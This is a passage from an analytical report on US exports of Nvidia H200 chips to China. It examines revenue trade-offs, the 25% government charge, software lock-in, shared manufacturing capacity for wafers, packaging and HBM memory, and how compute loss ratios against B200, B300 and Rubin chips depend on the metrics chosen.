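The sums would be larger if China had unrestricted access to the H200. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put Chinese demand in that case at $40 billion to $50 billion. If this is a year's demand, it equals roughly a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate. But TechInsights also said that new Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers", which means much of the money would replace other revenue.

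The two arguments for exports conflict here. Chinese sales bring in the most new money when Nvidia has chips to spare. In a shortage, they bring in only the difference between what the Chinese customer pays and what the displaced customer would have paid. If each new H200 displaces three quarters of a Blackwell, Nvidia gives up about $34,300 for a $27,000 sale and has less to spend on research.

### What the 25% charge takes

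The US government's 25% charge makes that comparison worse for Nvidia. If Nvidia bears all of it, the charge takes $6,750 of the $27,000 price and leaves $20,250. Nvidia then gains revenue from a new H200 only if less than about 59% of the memory in it would otherwise have gone into Blackwells. Without the charge, the threshold would be about 79%. These figures compare revenue, not profit, because Nvidia does not publish what either chip costs to make. The threshold does not apply to an H200 already in a warehouse, where almost all of the $20,250 is extra money unless someone else would have bought the chip.

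The charge also takes about a third of the gross profit on an average sale. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so $100 of sales leaves $75 after production costs, and the charge takes $25 of that. At the same margin, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would yield a gross profit of $1.8 billion before the charge and $1.2 billion after it. That $1.2 billion is about 4% of what Nvidia returned to its shareholders in the quarter.

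ITIF sees Washington's charge on H200 sales as a mistake because it wants American chipmakers to keep the money and reinvest it, particularly as China is spending tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry. TechInsights thought Nvidia might raise its prices enough to recover the charge or more. Chinese customers would then bear the charge, but they would also have more reason to consider Huawei. Washington also has a financial interest in the sales. Officials had expected 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in 2025, according to Capital Brief, and the H200 brings them a larger share of the revenue from a more expensive chip.

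A rough calculation shows how large the growth effect would have to be to replace the chips American buyers lose. An order for 100,000 H200s is worth $2.7 billion, or about 0.6% of a year of Nvidia's revenue at the October rate. If it displaces 75,000 B200s, as in IFP's maximum case, later output for American customers would have to rise by 75,000 chips, which is 1.7% of the 4.34 million B300-equivalents that IFP expected Nvidia to make in 2026. That percentage is nearly three times the order's share of revenue, and in the maximum case the order adds nothing to total revenue, because the lost Blackwell sales are worth more than the H200s. If the order displaces few B200s, the required increase is much smaller, but American buyers also have little to recover.

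### Market share and software habits

Supporters of exports have a better reply, which does not depend on Nvidia needing cash. They argue that Chinese developers who use American chips build up habits and software that tie them to those chips. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this case while urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes that campaign. In the CSIS article, Howell quoted Sacks's test for an export rule: "What maximizes our global market share?" Sacks feared that within five years the developing world would run on Huawei systems and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

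ITIF explains how a temporary loss of sales can become permanent. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform with many libraries and tools, and the most popular frameworks for building AI models support it. Huawei has its own platform, CANN. A company that moves from one to the other has to rewrite and retest its software, which can cause expensive delays, so after leaving Nvidia it may not want to switch back. As more developers write for CANN, its tools improve and the next company finds the move easier. A Chinese platform that matures at home can then compete for customers elsewhere. Brookings added in its August article that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across much of the world, which gives buyers there a reason to choose its data-centre chips if the American ones are only slightly better.

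Nvidia now relies mainly on the argument that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, as Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang also said that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Nvidia could follow that principle and still delay American orders by exporting H200s, which are not among the most advanced chips but contain memory that could go into B200s.

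Huang also says that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China powerful chips at all, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have commercial interests, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's needs large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

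Huawei's limited output is the main evidence against the claim that lost sales go to Chinese rivals. Feith (2026), citing IFP's estimates, told the same committee in June that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is at most 2.3% of the American total. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, another Chinese order does not immediately increase its output. The added demand may still raise Huawei's prices and persuade investors to fund new factories, so the claim is more credible over five years than over one. Sacks expects Chinese chipmakers to expand fast enough to compete abroad soon.

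China's low output also helps the market-share argument. IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026. By that measure, the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold in the October quarter would provide about 40% more computing power than an average quarter of that Chinese production. So exports that are small compared with Nvidia's American business can still be large enough to influence which software Chinese developers use.

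But Beijing also decides how many American chips its companies buy, so an American licence can keep Chinese developers on CUDA only if Beijing lets the chips in. ITIF takes the Chinese ban on Nvidia purchases in September 2025 as proof that American restrictions had been giving China what it wanted. The ban is equally good evidence that China can protect Huawei's market without help from Washington. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, according to Howell's CSIS article, and the government later let in only a limited number while encouraging companies to use domestic chips.

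## Whether export chips and domestic chips use the same scarce inputs

Howell is right that the H200 and Vera Rubin contain different parts, but TSMC and the memory makers can produce many of those parts on the same machines. How much an export reduces the supply to American buyers depends on which chip they are waiting for and how much time manufacturers have to switch production.

### Identical parts and shared equipment

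In the pump factory example, the two pumps were unit rivals because they used the same motors. If the large pumps had needed a bigger motor that the supplier wound on the same machines, the two pumps would have been capacity rivals instead.

IFP sets the threshold for capacity rivalry at about 70% shared equipment and calls it a soft boundary. It also counts two chips as capacity rivals, whatever the percentage, if a manufacturer is converting production lines from one chip's process to the other's.

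Capacity is harder to move than finished parts because a supplier has to agree to make something different and may have a better use for its machines. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), ordinary computer memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, by March 2026. A memory maker that lost an H200 order might therefore have made memory for laptops or servers instead of HBM for another AI chip.

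The table compares the H200's inputs with those of four chips that American companies want.

| Chip | Logic process | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4N (5nm family) | CoWoS-S | HBM3e, 8 dies per stack |
| B200 | 4NP (5nm family) | CoWoS-L | HBM3e, 8 dies per stack |
| B300 | 4NP (5nm family) | CoWoS-L | HBM3e, 12 dies per stack |
| Rubin | 3nm | CoWoS-L | HBM4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3e, 8 dies per stack |

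### Logic wafers

TSMC makes the logic dies for the H200, a Hopper chip, with a process called 4N, and those for Blackwell chips with 4NP. Both are custom versions of its 5nm technology. IFP explains that all the processes in this family use the same transistor design and the same core machines for printing, etching and depositing material. They differ in settings such as temperature and pressure, so TSMC can switch a line from Hopper to Blackwell without replacing its main tools. A finished Hopper die can't be used in a Blackwell chip, so IFP classes the two as rivals for manufacturing capacity.

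Rubin's 3nm process is less similar to 4N, but the two still share most of their machines. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that about 85% to 90% of tools are common to its 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and future 2nm processes. Wei said converting capacity was "not free", but the overlap made it much easier. TSMC was then using 7nm capacity to support 5nm production while it converted 5nm lines to 3nm. It was still converting 5nm tools in Tainan, Taiwan, in April 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

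Wei's percentage is a share of tools, not wafers. A converted line still needs the other 10% to 15% of its tools, and a large overlap doesn't help much if those are the hardest to buy. The percentage also doesn't show how long a conversion takes or how many 3nm wafers the line can make afterwards.

Converting older production lines has become more valuable because TSMC is short of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more 3nm machines. Older lines already have them. IFP argues that a long run of H200s could occupy 5nm lines that TSMC would otherwise have converted for Rubin and other new chips.

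That is plausible, but Blackwell also needs the 5nm lines. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, so TSMC had to keep much of those lines for American orders regardless of what happened in China. In 2026, an H200 wafer is therefore more likely to displace a Blackwell wafer than a Rubin one.

Phones are also a more direct source of 3nm wafers than old H200 lines, because phone makers already use the 3nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of the year's 3nm phone wafers, or about 22,000, to AI chips would be enough for roughly 100,000 more Rubins, if Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging for them.

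### Packaging

The wiring in a CoWoS package runs through a thin layer called an interposer. In CoWoS-S, which the H200 uses, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In CoWoS-L, which Blackwell and Rubin use, it is made of organic material with small silicon bridges inside. According to IFP, the two versions share machines for bonding dies, cutting them apart and attaching the package to its base, but TSMC makes the interposers differently. The wiring in the CoWoS-L bridges resembles that of CoWoS-S, so the two versions probably also share some interposer equipment.

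TSMC has shifted packaging capacity between CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L before. In early 2025, Huang announced plans to move CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L for Blackwell, and analysts expected CoWoS-L to grow from 35% to 45% of all CoWoS capacity in a single quarter. In the CSIS article, Howell argues that Rubin's larger packages will require TSMC to restructure and expand its packaging capacity. If so, older CoWoS-S lines are obvious candidates for conversion, and orders for H200s could slow that conversion.

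The H200 and Google's TPU v7 both use CoWoS-S, and IFP rates them as unit rivals in packaging. That rating assumes TSMC does the packaging. But IFP's industry sources say Amkor, an American packaging company with an agreement to use CoWoS, handles most of the H200s for China. Chiam and colleagues also report that Nvidia turned to Amkor for them. An H200 packaged at Amkor doesn't use TSMC's own packaging lines. It could still delay an American chip if Amkor would otherwise have taken on some of TSMC's other work, but IFP notes that Amkor's capacity isn't publicly known.

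Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that CoWoS packaging capacity was still tight but easing, and that wafers had become the main limit. TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. Of Howell's three differences between the H200 and Rubin, packaging best supports the claim that exports take little supply from American buyers.

### Memory

Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI325X use the same 8-die HBM3e stacks as the H200 and the B200, so all four chips compete for the same stacks. One sentence in IFP's report lists the B200 among the chips with 12-die stacks, but the rest of the report and Micron's product information list it with 8-die stacks. The figure of 75,000 displaced B200s does not depend on that sentence.

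H200 orders can displace B200s only if Nvidia is still making B200s. The newer B300 needs stacks of 12 memory dies, and a chip designed for one stack height cannot use another. Nvidia does not publish sales of each Blackwell model, so outsiders cannot tell how many B200s an H200 order in 2026 could have displaced. If Nvidia had moved mostly to B300s, competition for the same memory stacks would have had little effect.

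H200s and B300s still compete for memory dies at an earlier stage, because each supplier uses the same HBM3e dies for both stack heights. A memory maker prints the dies on a wafer, etches vertical channels through them, and fills the channels with copper to carry signals and power up the stack. It then thins the dies and bonds them together. For a 12-die stack, SK Hynix thins the dies about 40% more and adds short bursts of heat to keep them aligned, but it uses the same production lines.

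Until it is thinned, the same memory die can go into an H200 or a B300. This is closer to unit rivalry than IFP's label of capacity rivalry suggests. However, the memory maker has to change its plans to shift dies between H200s and B300s, whereas Nvidia can divide finished 8-die stacks between H200s and B200s by itself.

Rubin uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the HBM3e in the H200, and whether the two chips compete for memory wafers depends on the supplier. SK Hynix and Micron, which together had close to 80% of the HBM market in mid-2025, each make HBM3e and HBM4 dies with the same manufacturing process, called 1b at SK Hynix and 1β at Micron. An H200 with SK Hynix memory can therefore compete with a Rubin for wafers. An H200 with Samsung memory mostly cannot, because Samsung, which had most of the rest of the market, uses a separate process called 1c for HBM4.

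Howell names Samsung and SK Hynix as the makers of Rubin's memory, and Chiam and colleagues found Micron lagging in HBM4. If Micron supplies little of Rubin's memory, H200s and Rubins compete for memory wafers mainly at SK Hynix. IFP thinks SK Hynix's output depends at least as much on die-bonding machines, nearly all of which come from Hanmi, as on wafers. HBM3e and HBM4 also use some of the same equipment for the copper channels and for stacking, so H200s and Rubins could compete for that equipment too. The overlap is incomplete because HBM4 has a different density of channels and customers have to approve the new stacks.

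Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. Switching a wafer from HBM3e to HBM4 would therefore yield up to a quarter fewer bits.

Howell also misidentifies the H200's memory as "TSMC HBM3". It is HBM3e, supplied by memory companies such as Micron. However, TSMC lists base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, among the products of its 3nm process, so some memory stacks do add to the demand for 3nm wafers.

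### How quickly manufacturers can switch

The B200 is the only American chip that Nvidia can make within weeks from inputs it had set aside for H200s. If Nvidia cancels an order for 100,000 H200s, it has 600,000 spare memory stacks, but turning them into 75,000 B200s also takes 150,000 Blackwell dies and the CoWoS-L capacity to package them. If those dies are the scarcest input, the stacks stay in storage. Google's TPU v7 uses the same stacks, but Google could get them only if Nvidia gave up its supply.

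Within a year, suppliers have many more ways to shift production. Memory makers can move from 8-die to 12-die stacks, and SK Hynix can use more of its wafers for HBM4. TSMC can move lines from Hopper to Blackwell and convert some to 3nm. The H200 then competes for inputs with B300s, Rubins and other companies' AI chips, and Howell's claim that there is "no practical way to shift production" does not hold. But the number of American chips displaced is harder to calculate. Dividing one chip's stack count by another's no longer works, because the number depends on which stage of production is full and which customer the supplier serves next.

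Over several years, manufacturers can convert or replace almost any equipment, but they can also add capacity. TSMC does not normally expand a process once it has reached its planned capacity. It made an exception for 3nm in April 2026, with new factories due to start volume production in Tainan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In October it announced another Tainan factory for the first half of 2028 and moved the Arizona start date up to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the company's earnings call.

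Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years from March 2026, so the argument from shared equipment is strongest for H200s that Nvidia makes during that period. By early 2028, Rubin and its successors will probably have replaced Blackwell in most American orders, so the memory stack that the H200 shares with the B200 will matter much less.

### What happened in March 2026

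On 5 March 2026, the Financial Times first reported Nvidia's switch from H200s to Rubins, citing two unnamed sources. Reuters could not confirm the story that day, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded. IFP sees the switch as evidence of a trade-off, while Howell sees Nvidia's preference for its newer chips as a sign that American customers come first and lose nothing.

If the report was accurate, some of TSMC's capacity can serve either chip, as both interpretations require, but the report did not identify which capacity. TSMC cannot turn a 4N line into a 3nm line in a few days, and Amkor was doing most of the packaging for these H200s. Nvidia may have changed its order within its reserved share of TSMC's output and left TSMC to rearrange the lines, in which case the additional Rubins would have appeared only months later. No one has published how many additional Rubins there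 were, so the episode cannot be used to calculate how many Rubins TSMC could make by giving up one H200.

The switch also did not test what Nvidia does when American and Chinese customers both want the capacity. Beijing had not approved imports, and Nvidia had just said that its American licences covered only "small amounts", as TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) also noted. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times report said that Nvidia had decided it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the two countries. With Chinese sales blocked, Nvidia gave the capacity to Rubin. This is useful evidence about opportunity cost because it identifies Nvidia's next-best product, but it is poor evidence that Nvidia would have chosen American orders if Chinese buyers had been free to buy.

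The timing may also have had another cause. On 16 March Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin platform's seven new chips were in full production, so it would have needed more capacity for them that month anyway.

Nvidia's decision to restart H200 production later in March was a better test because China had given some approvals by then. If American orders came first, the new H200s used only capacity that Rubin and Blackwell could not use; otherwise, some American customers waited longer. Nvidia's production plans from before and after the restart would show which happened, but the company has not released them.

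### Chips already built

Exporting an H200 from stock deprives American buyers of at most that one chip, and only if one of them would have paid enough for it. This applies to the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in late 2025 and to the roughly 600,000 that Reuters reported in Hong Kong. The chips in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million memory stacks, enough for 450,000 B200s, but Nvidia can no longer use those stacks for anything else.

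Nvidia's accounts for 2025 show how little a finished export chip can be worth to anyone else. When the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 that April, Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April, it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and commitments to buy parts for more H20s. Nvidia said the charge was smaller than expected because it could reuse some of the materials.

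Those reusable materials had an opportunity cost, since Nvidia could put them into other products. The finished H20s had very little, by Nvidia's own estimate. But a write-down reflects what a company expects to recover, and Nvidia was too pessimistic about some of the stock. In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge. Nvidia did not say whether that customer was American, but the sale shows that a chip designed for China can have buyers elsewhere.

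Finishing a partly built H200 for China deprives American buyers of the memory and packaging it still needs, but not of the silicon already in it. A Hopper die cannot become a Blackwell die, but the memory stacks can still go into a B200 until Nvidia attaches them to the Hopper die.

Selling from stock can also lead to new production. If Nvidia exports 100,000 stored H200s and then makes 100,000 more to replace them, it uses as much memory as if it had built the exported chips to order. Nvidia is unlikely to replace them at the moment. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained only about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Reuters, and far more are waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing let those in, American buyers would lose no B200s or Rubins, and they would lose H200s only if Nvidia still owned the stored chips and had an American customer for them.

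## How the conversion ratio depends on what is counted

IFP reached its ratio of 1.7 for the H200 and the B200 by treating memory stacks as the scarce input and measuring computing power in FP8 operations. Other reasonable choices give ratios from about 1.1 to 3.4 for the same two chips.

The compute loss ratio is the exchange rate between chips multiplied by the performance ratio. Suppose an H200 contains *a* units of the scarce input and has performance *s*, while a B200 contains *b* units and has performance *t*. Then

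compute loss ratio = (a/b) × (t/s) = (t/b) ÷ (s/a).

The second form, which is often easier to use, divides the performance one unit of the scarce input provides in a B200 by the performance it provides in an H200. As in IFP's calculation, the supply of that input cannot grow.

### Speed, bandwidth and number formats

If memory stacks are scarce, the exchange rate is 0.75 however performance is measured. Of the ratios in the table, IFP published only the one for FP8. The others are new calculations that apply the same formula to Nvidia's listed specifications for the H200 and B200.

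| Measure | H200 | B200 | Performance ratio | Compute loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (teraflops) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 1.7 |
| FP16 speed (teraflops) | 990 | 2,250 | 2.27 | 1.7 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 1.7 |
| FP4 speed for the B200, FP8 for the H200 | 1,979 | 9,000 | 4.55 | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Bandwidth of links to other chips (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.5 |

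For training, where processor speed matters most, FP8 and FP16 give the same ratio, so the choice between them does not affect the comparison. Most models in 2025 were still trained in 16-bit formats, according to IFP, and 8-bit training was only beginning to spread.

The ratio falls to 1.25 when it is based on memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. The B200 moves 1 terabyte per second through each stack, and the H200 moves 0.8. When the ratio is based on the capacity of each stack, it is exactly 1.

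Many workloads fall between these cases. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends analysing them with a roofline model, which compares a chip's speed and bandwidth with the number of operations a task performs on each byte it reads from memory. If that number is *I*, the chip can run no faster than the lower of its peak speed and its bandwidth multiplied by *I*. For the H200 and B200 at FP8,

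compute loss ratio = 0.75 × min(4,500, 8I) ÷ min(1,979, 4.8I).

The ratio is 1.25 when *I* is below about 412 operations per byte, where memory bandwidth limits both chips. It rises to 1.5 at 500 operations per byte and levels off at 1.7 above about 562, where both processors run at full speed.

Generating text for a single user has a low *I*. The processor reads each of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. At FP8 a weight is one byte, so *I* is about 2. When a company serves many users at once, the processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises *I* by about 2 per user. An H200 would need roughly 200 simultaneous users to reach its peak speed, and more in practice, because it also has to read stored data about each user's conversation. The right ratio for inference therefore depends partly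 on how busy the service is.

### How much FP4 matters in 2026

The ratio of 3.4 applies only if American developers can calculate in FP4, Chinese developers have to use FP8, and processor speed is the bottleneck for both. The last condition often fails when a model is generating text. IFP points out that an H200 can store a model's weights in FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic, so it reads half as much data as it would if the weights were stored in FP8.

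For example, the weights of a 100-billion-weight model take up 100 gigabytes in FP8, which an H200 can read in about 21 milliseconds and a B200 in 12.5. In FP4, they take up about 50 gigabytes, and the read times fall to about 10 and 6 milliseconds. Because both chips speed up by the same factor, the compute loss ratio stays at 1.25.

FP4 could make more difference in training and in reading users' input, where processor speed is usually the limit. But in December 2025, industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS model used FP4 for only part of the arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips had to run it at FP8 speed. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that do not support 4-bit training. Nvidia had reported promising results from 4-bit training, but with a 12-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading ones.

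Some chip designers are preparing for wider use of FP4. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) describes an inference chip that can calculate in FP4, and Microsoft lists its FP4 speed as twice its FP8 speed. Nvidia lists Rubin's FP4 training speed as 35,000 teraflops, also double the FP8 figure. Amazon's Trainium3 is no faster at FP4 than at FP8, according to a Microsoft table in heise online's *Microsoft Azure*.

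The research institute Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widely used. If FP4 takes as long from Blackwell's launch in 2024, it will be common in 2027 or 2028, so FP8 is the safer basis for comparing what the two chips can do in 2026. But a B200 that an American company fails to get this year would probably still have been in use in 2028, so a ratio based on FP8 may understate the loss over the chip's lifetime.

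Del Sozzo and colleagues also object to mixing formats because it treats less precise arithmetic as equivalent to more precise arithmetic. "Huang's law", a rule of thumb about the progress of Nvidia's chips, compares FP16 speeds for older chips with FP4 speeds for newer ones, which is partly why it gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate.

### Which part is scarce

If the shortage is of logic dies, the compute loss ratio falls to 1.14. An H200 has one logic die and a B200 has two, so the exchange rate is 0.5, and

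0.5 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 1.14.

Each Blackwell die provides 2,250 teraflops at FP8, only 14% more than a Hopper die, so most of the B200's advantage comes from having two dies. IFP claims that a wafer of Blackwell processors yields more computing power than a wafer of Hoppers. This is true at FP8, but the difference is small if the dies are about the same size and equally likely to work.

Packaging is harder to count because neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes how much capacity each chip uses. A B200 has twice as many logic dies as an H200 and a third more memory stacks. If the packaging each chip needs scales with the total area of these parts, a B200 needs between 1.33 and 2 times as much as an H200. The exchange rate would then be between 0.5 and 0.75, and the compute loss ratio between 1.14 and 1.7. This estimate is rough because the two chips use different versions of CoWoS.

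Memory can be counted in stacks or in dies. The choice makes no difference for the B200, because it and the H200 both have 8 dies in each stack. It does matter for chips with 12 dies in each stack. Microsoft's Maia 200 has six stacks of 12 dies, according to Lockwood's *Maia 200* and NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. The H200 also has six stacks, so IFP's method, which counts stacks, gives an exchange rate of 1 and a compute loss ratio of 2.6. But a Maia contains 72 memory dies and an H200 contains 48. Counting dies, the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 67,000 Maias, and the compute loss ratio falls to 1.7.

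The table repeats the calculation for other American chips, using FP8 speeds. The ratios by die are this report's own calculations. Trainium3's count of four memory stacks is inferred from its 144 gigabytes of memory, since a 12-die stack holds 36 gigabytes.

| Chip | Memory stacks | Memory dies | Ratio by stack | Ratio by die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8 | 64 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 64 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
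| Maia 200 | 6 | 72 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Trainium3 | 4 | 48 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| B300 | 8 | 96 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Memory dies are a better unit than stacks for the last three chips, because an H200 order reduces the supply of dies available for them, not the supply of finished stacks. IFP's highest ratio, 2.6, comes from counting a 12-die stack as equal to an 8-die stack.

The B300 result also weakens the case for using 1.7 as a general figure. A B300 has 50% more memory dies than a B200 but the same FP8 speed. If Nvidia would have used the memory for B300s, the American loss measured by FP8 speed is only about 14% larger than China's gain. The extra dies are still useful because they let each chip hold a larger model or serve more users at once.

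### Older chips and slower chips

If Nvidia exported B200s instead of H200s, each one would displace an identical B200, so the ratio would be 1 regardless of the scarce part or performance measure chosen.

The ratio of about 1 for the proposed B30A also holds whichever part is scarce, because IFP describes the reported design as half a B300 in logic dies, memory stacks, processor speed and bandwidth. The ratio therefore depends less on which part is scarce than the 1.7 for the H200 does.

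The H200's ratio is above 1 because newer chips do more with the same inputs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, a chip two years newer is about 2.6 times as fast and has 1.5 times the bandwidth. Part of the gain comes from using more dies and memory stacks, so the compute loss ratio rises more slowly than speed. Still, the ratio for an exported H200 will tend to rise as American buyers move to newer chips, and it will rise faster when measured by speed than by bandwidth.

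Rubin gives an idea of how far it could rise. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, twice the 144 gigabytes in an H200's stacks. If both types of memory needed the same wafer area per gigabyte, the exchange rate would be 0.5. Rubin's HBM4 needs up to a third more, which could lower the rate to 0.375. Rubin's preliminary FP8 speed of 17,500 teraflops then gives a ratio between

0.375 × 17,500 ÷ 1,979 = 3.3

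and 4.4. That range applies only if wafers for memory are the limit and the supplier can use them for either type, as SK Hynix can, so it is much less certain than the figure for the B200.

The ratio can also be high without a generation gap between the chips. If logic dies are scarce, making a slowed-down H20 instead of an H200 sacrifices 6.7 units of FP8 computing power for each unit exported.

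The same problem could have affected a slower Blackwell. IFP noted that Nvidia might disable some of the cores in a B200 or B300 instead of building a chip with half the parts. A chip slowed by 30% to 50% this way would use all the inputs of a full-speed one, so the ratio would be between 1.4 and 2. Using dies with faulty cores would lower the opportunity cost, since Nvidia could not have sold those dies in full-speed chips.

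A high ratio does not necessarily mean that American buyers lose more chips. If Nvidia used the memory for 100,000 H200s to make 75,000 B200s for China instead, American buyers would lose just as much computing power. The ratio would fall from 1.7 to 1.0 only because China would gain more.

### H100-equivalents, B300-equivalents and TPP

Analysts often add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of one reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor speed, although its memory bandwidth is 40% higher.

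IFP has used several units. Its October 2025 report converted chips into B300-equivalents by TPP, but its December report used the B300's FP8 speed. In March 2026, IFP cited an estimate that OpenAI had about two million H200-equivalents, measured by TPP. The table converts an order for 100,000 H200s, and the 75,000 B200s it could displace, into each unit.

| Unit | 100,000 H200s | 75,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
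| H100-equivalents, by 8-bit speed | 100,000 | 171,000 |
| H200-equivalents, by TPP | 100,000 | 171,000 |
| B300-equivalents, by FP8 speed | 44,000 | 75,000 |
| B300-equivalents, by TPP | 29,000 | 50,000 |
| Total TPP | 1.58 billion | 2.70 billion |

The ratio between the two columns is 1.7 in every row. Changing the unit changes the order's apparent size but not the relative loss, because the performance ratio between the H200 and B200 is the same whether measured at FP8 or by TPP.

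Comparing totals in different units causes errors. IFP's forecast for American companies in 2026 is 6.89 million B300-equivalents measured by TPP, or 26.1 million H100-equivalents, so an order for 100,000 H200s would be about 0.4% of that output. Dividing the order's 44,000 B300-equivalents at FP8 by the TPP-based 6.89 million instead gives more than 0.6%, an overestimate of about two thirds.

Sources that use the label "H100-equivalent" can still calculate it differently. IFP's two totals imply that a B300 is worth 3.8 H100s, while Epoch AI's method gives about 2.3. IFP's ratio is higher because TPP takes into account the B300's unusually high FP4 speed. Epoch AI says that the choice between 8-bit speed and TPP rarely matters, but the B300 is an exception. For some purposes, Epoch AI also uses a measure much like TPP, as in *Chip performance per dollar*.

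Published TPP figures for the B300 also differ. The lowest is 54,000. Lockwood gives an FP4 speed for the HGX version that works out to 56,000, and IFP's conversions imply 60,000, which matches the faster version in Nvidia's larger GB300 systems. An order for 100,000 H200s converts to about 29,000 B300-equivalents at the lowest figure and 26,000 at the highest.

These choices greatly affect estimates of the American lead. IFP calculated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if Blackwells ran at FP8, and 49 times as much if they ran at FP4. Its earlier estimate, based on TPP, was 31 times as much.

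### What peak figures leave out

To account for actual use, an analyst has to multiply the compute loss ratio by the B200's utilization (the share of its peak speed that it reaches) and divide by the H200's. If both chips reach 40%, the ratio stays at 1.7. It falls to 1 only if the B200's utilization is about 59% of the H200's.

When two chips come from different manufacturers, the ratio of their TPP can differ greatly from the ratio of their actual performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H200's TPP, but DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 and the B200 come from the same company and use the same software platform, so the ratio of their TPP is probably closer to the ratio of their performance in training.

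The gap is harder to predict in inference, where the links between chips matter more. Nvidia has advertised the GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times as fast as the H200. Used as a performance ratio, that figure would give a compute loss ratio above 22, but IFP found that it came from test conditions unusually favourable to Blackwell. The GB200 ran at FP4 and the H200 at FP8, which accounts for a factor of 2. The test also required very quick responses from a large mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts and runs best on many closely linked chips. Nvidia's fast NVLink network connects 72 Blackwells but only 8 H200s, and IFP attributes another factor of 3.5 to that difference.

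Removing both factors leaves a performance ratio of about 4.3. Nvidia reported the same figure in a separate test of a B200 running at FP8 without the larger network. At an exchange rate of 0.75, a performance ratio of 4.3 gives a compute loss ratio of 3.2, nearly double IFP's. One manufacturer's test of one kind of model is weak evidence for a general ratio, but it shows that estimates based on peak speed can understate the loss as well as overstate it.

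IFP then divides the 4.3 by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper, and gets 1.7, which matches its compute loss ratio only by coincidence. Adjusting for price helps to estimate what a Chinese company can build with a given budget. It doesn't help to measure the American loss in a shortage, because a buyer who orders more chips to make up for their slower speed also uses more memory. The same caution applies to Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of the B300 and the H200, in which the gap shrinks from 3.54 by TPP to 2.57 by TPP per dollar.

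Independent measures of inference are improving. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the company's public benchmark, which times different chips on the same models, including on long coding tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while total 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have apparently improved more at running agents than in 8-bit speed, so a ratio based on the index could be higher than 1.7.

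The way a company arranges its chips also affects how much work they do. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of using one group of chips to read users' input and another to generate the output. Each group can then specialise, so the data centre gets more work from chips with the same peak performance. Chinese companies could get more from H200s this way by assigning them mainly to generating text, because H200s have high memory bandwidth relative to their processing speed.

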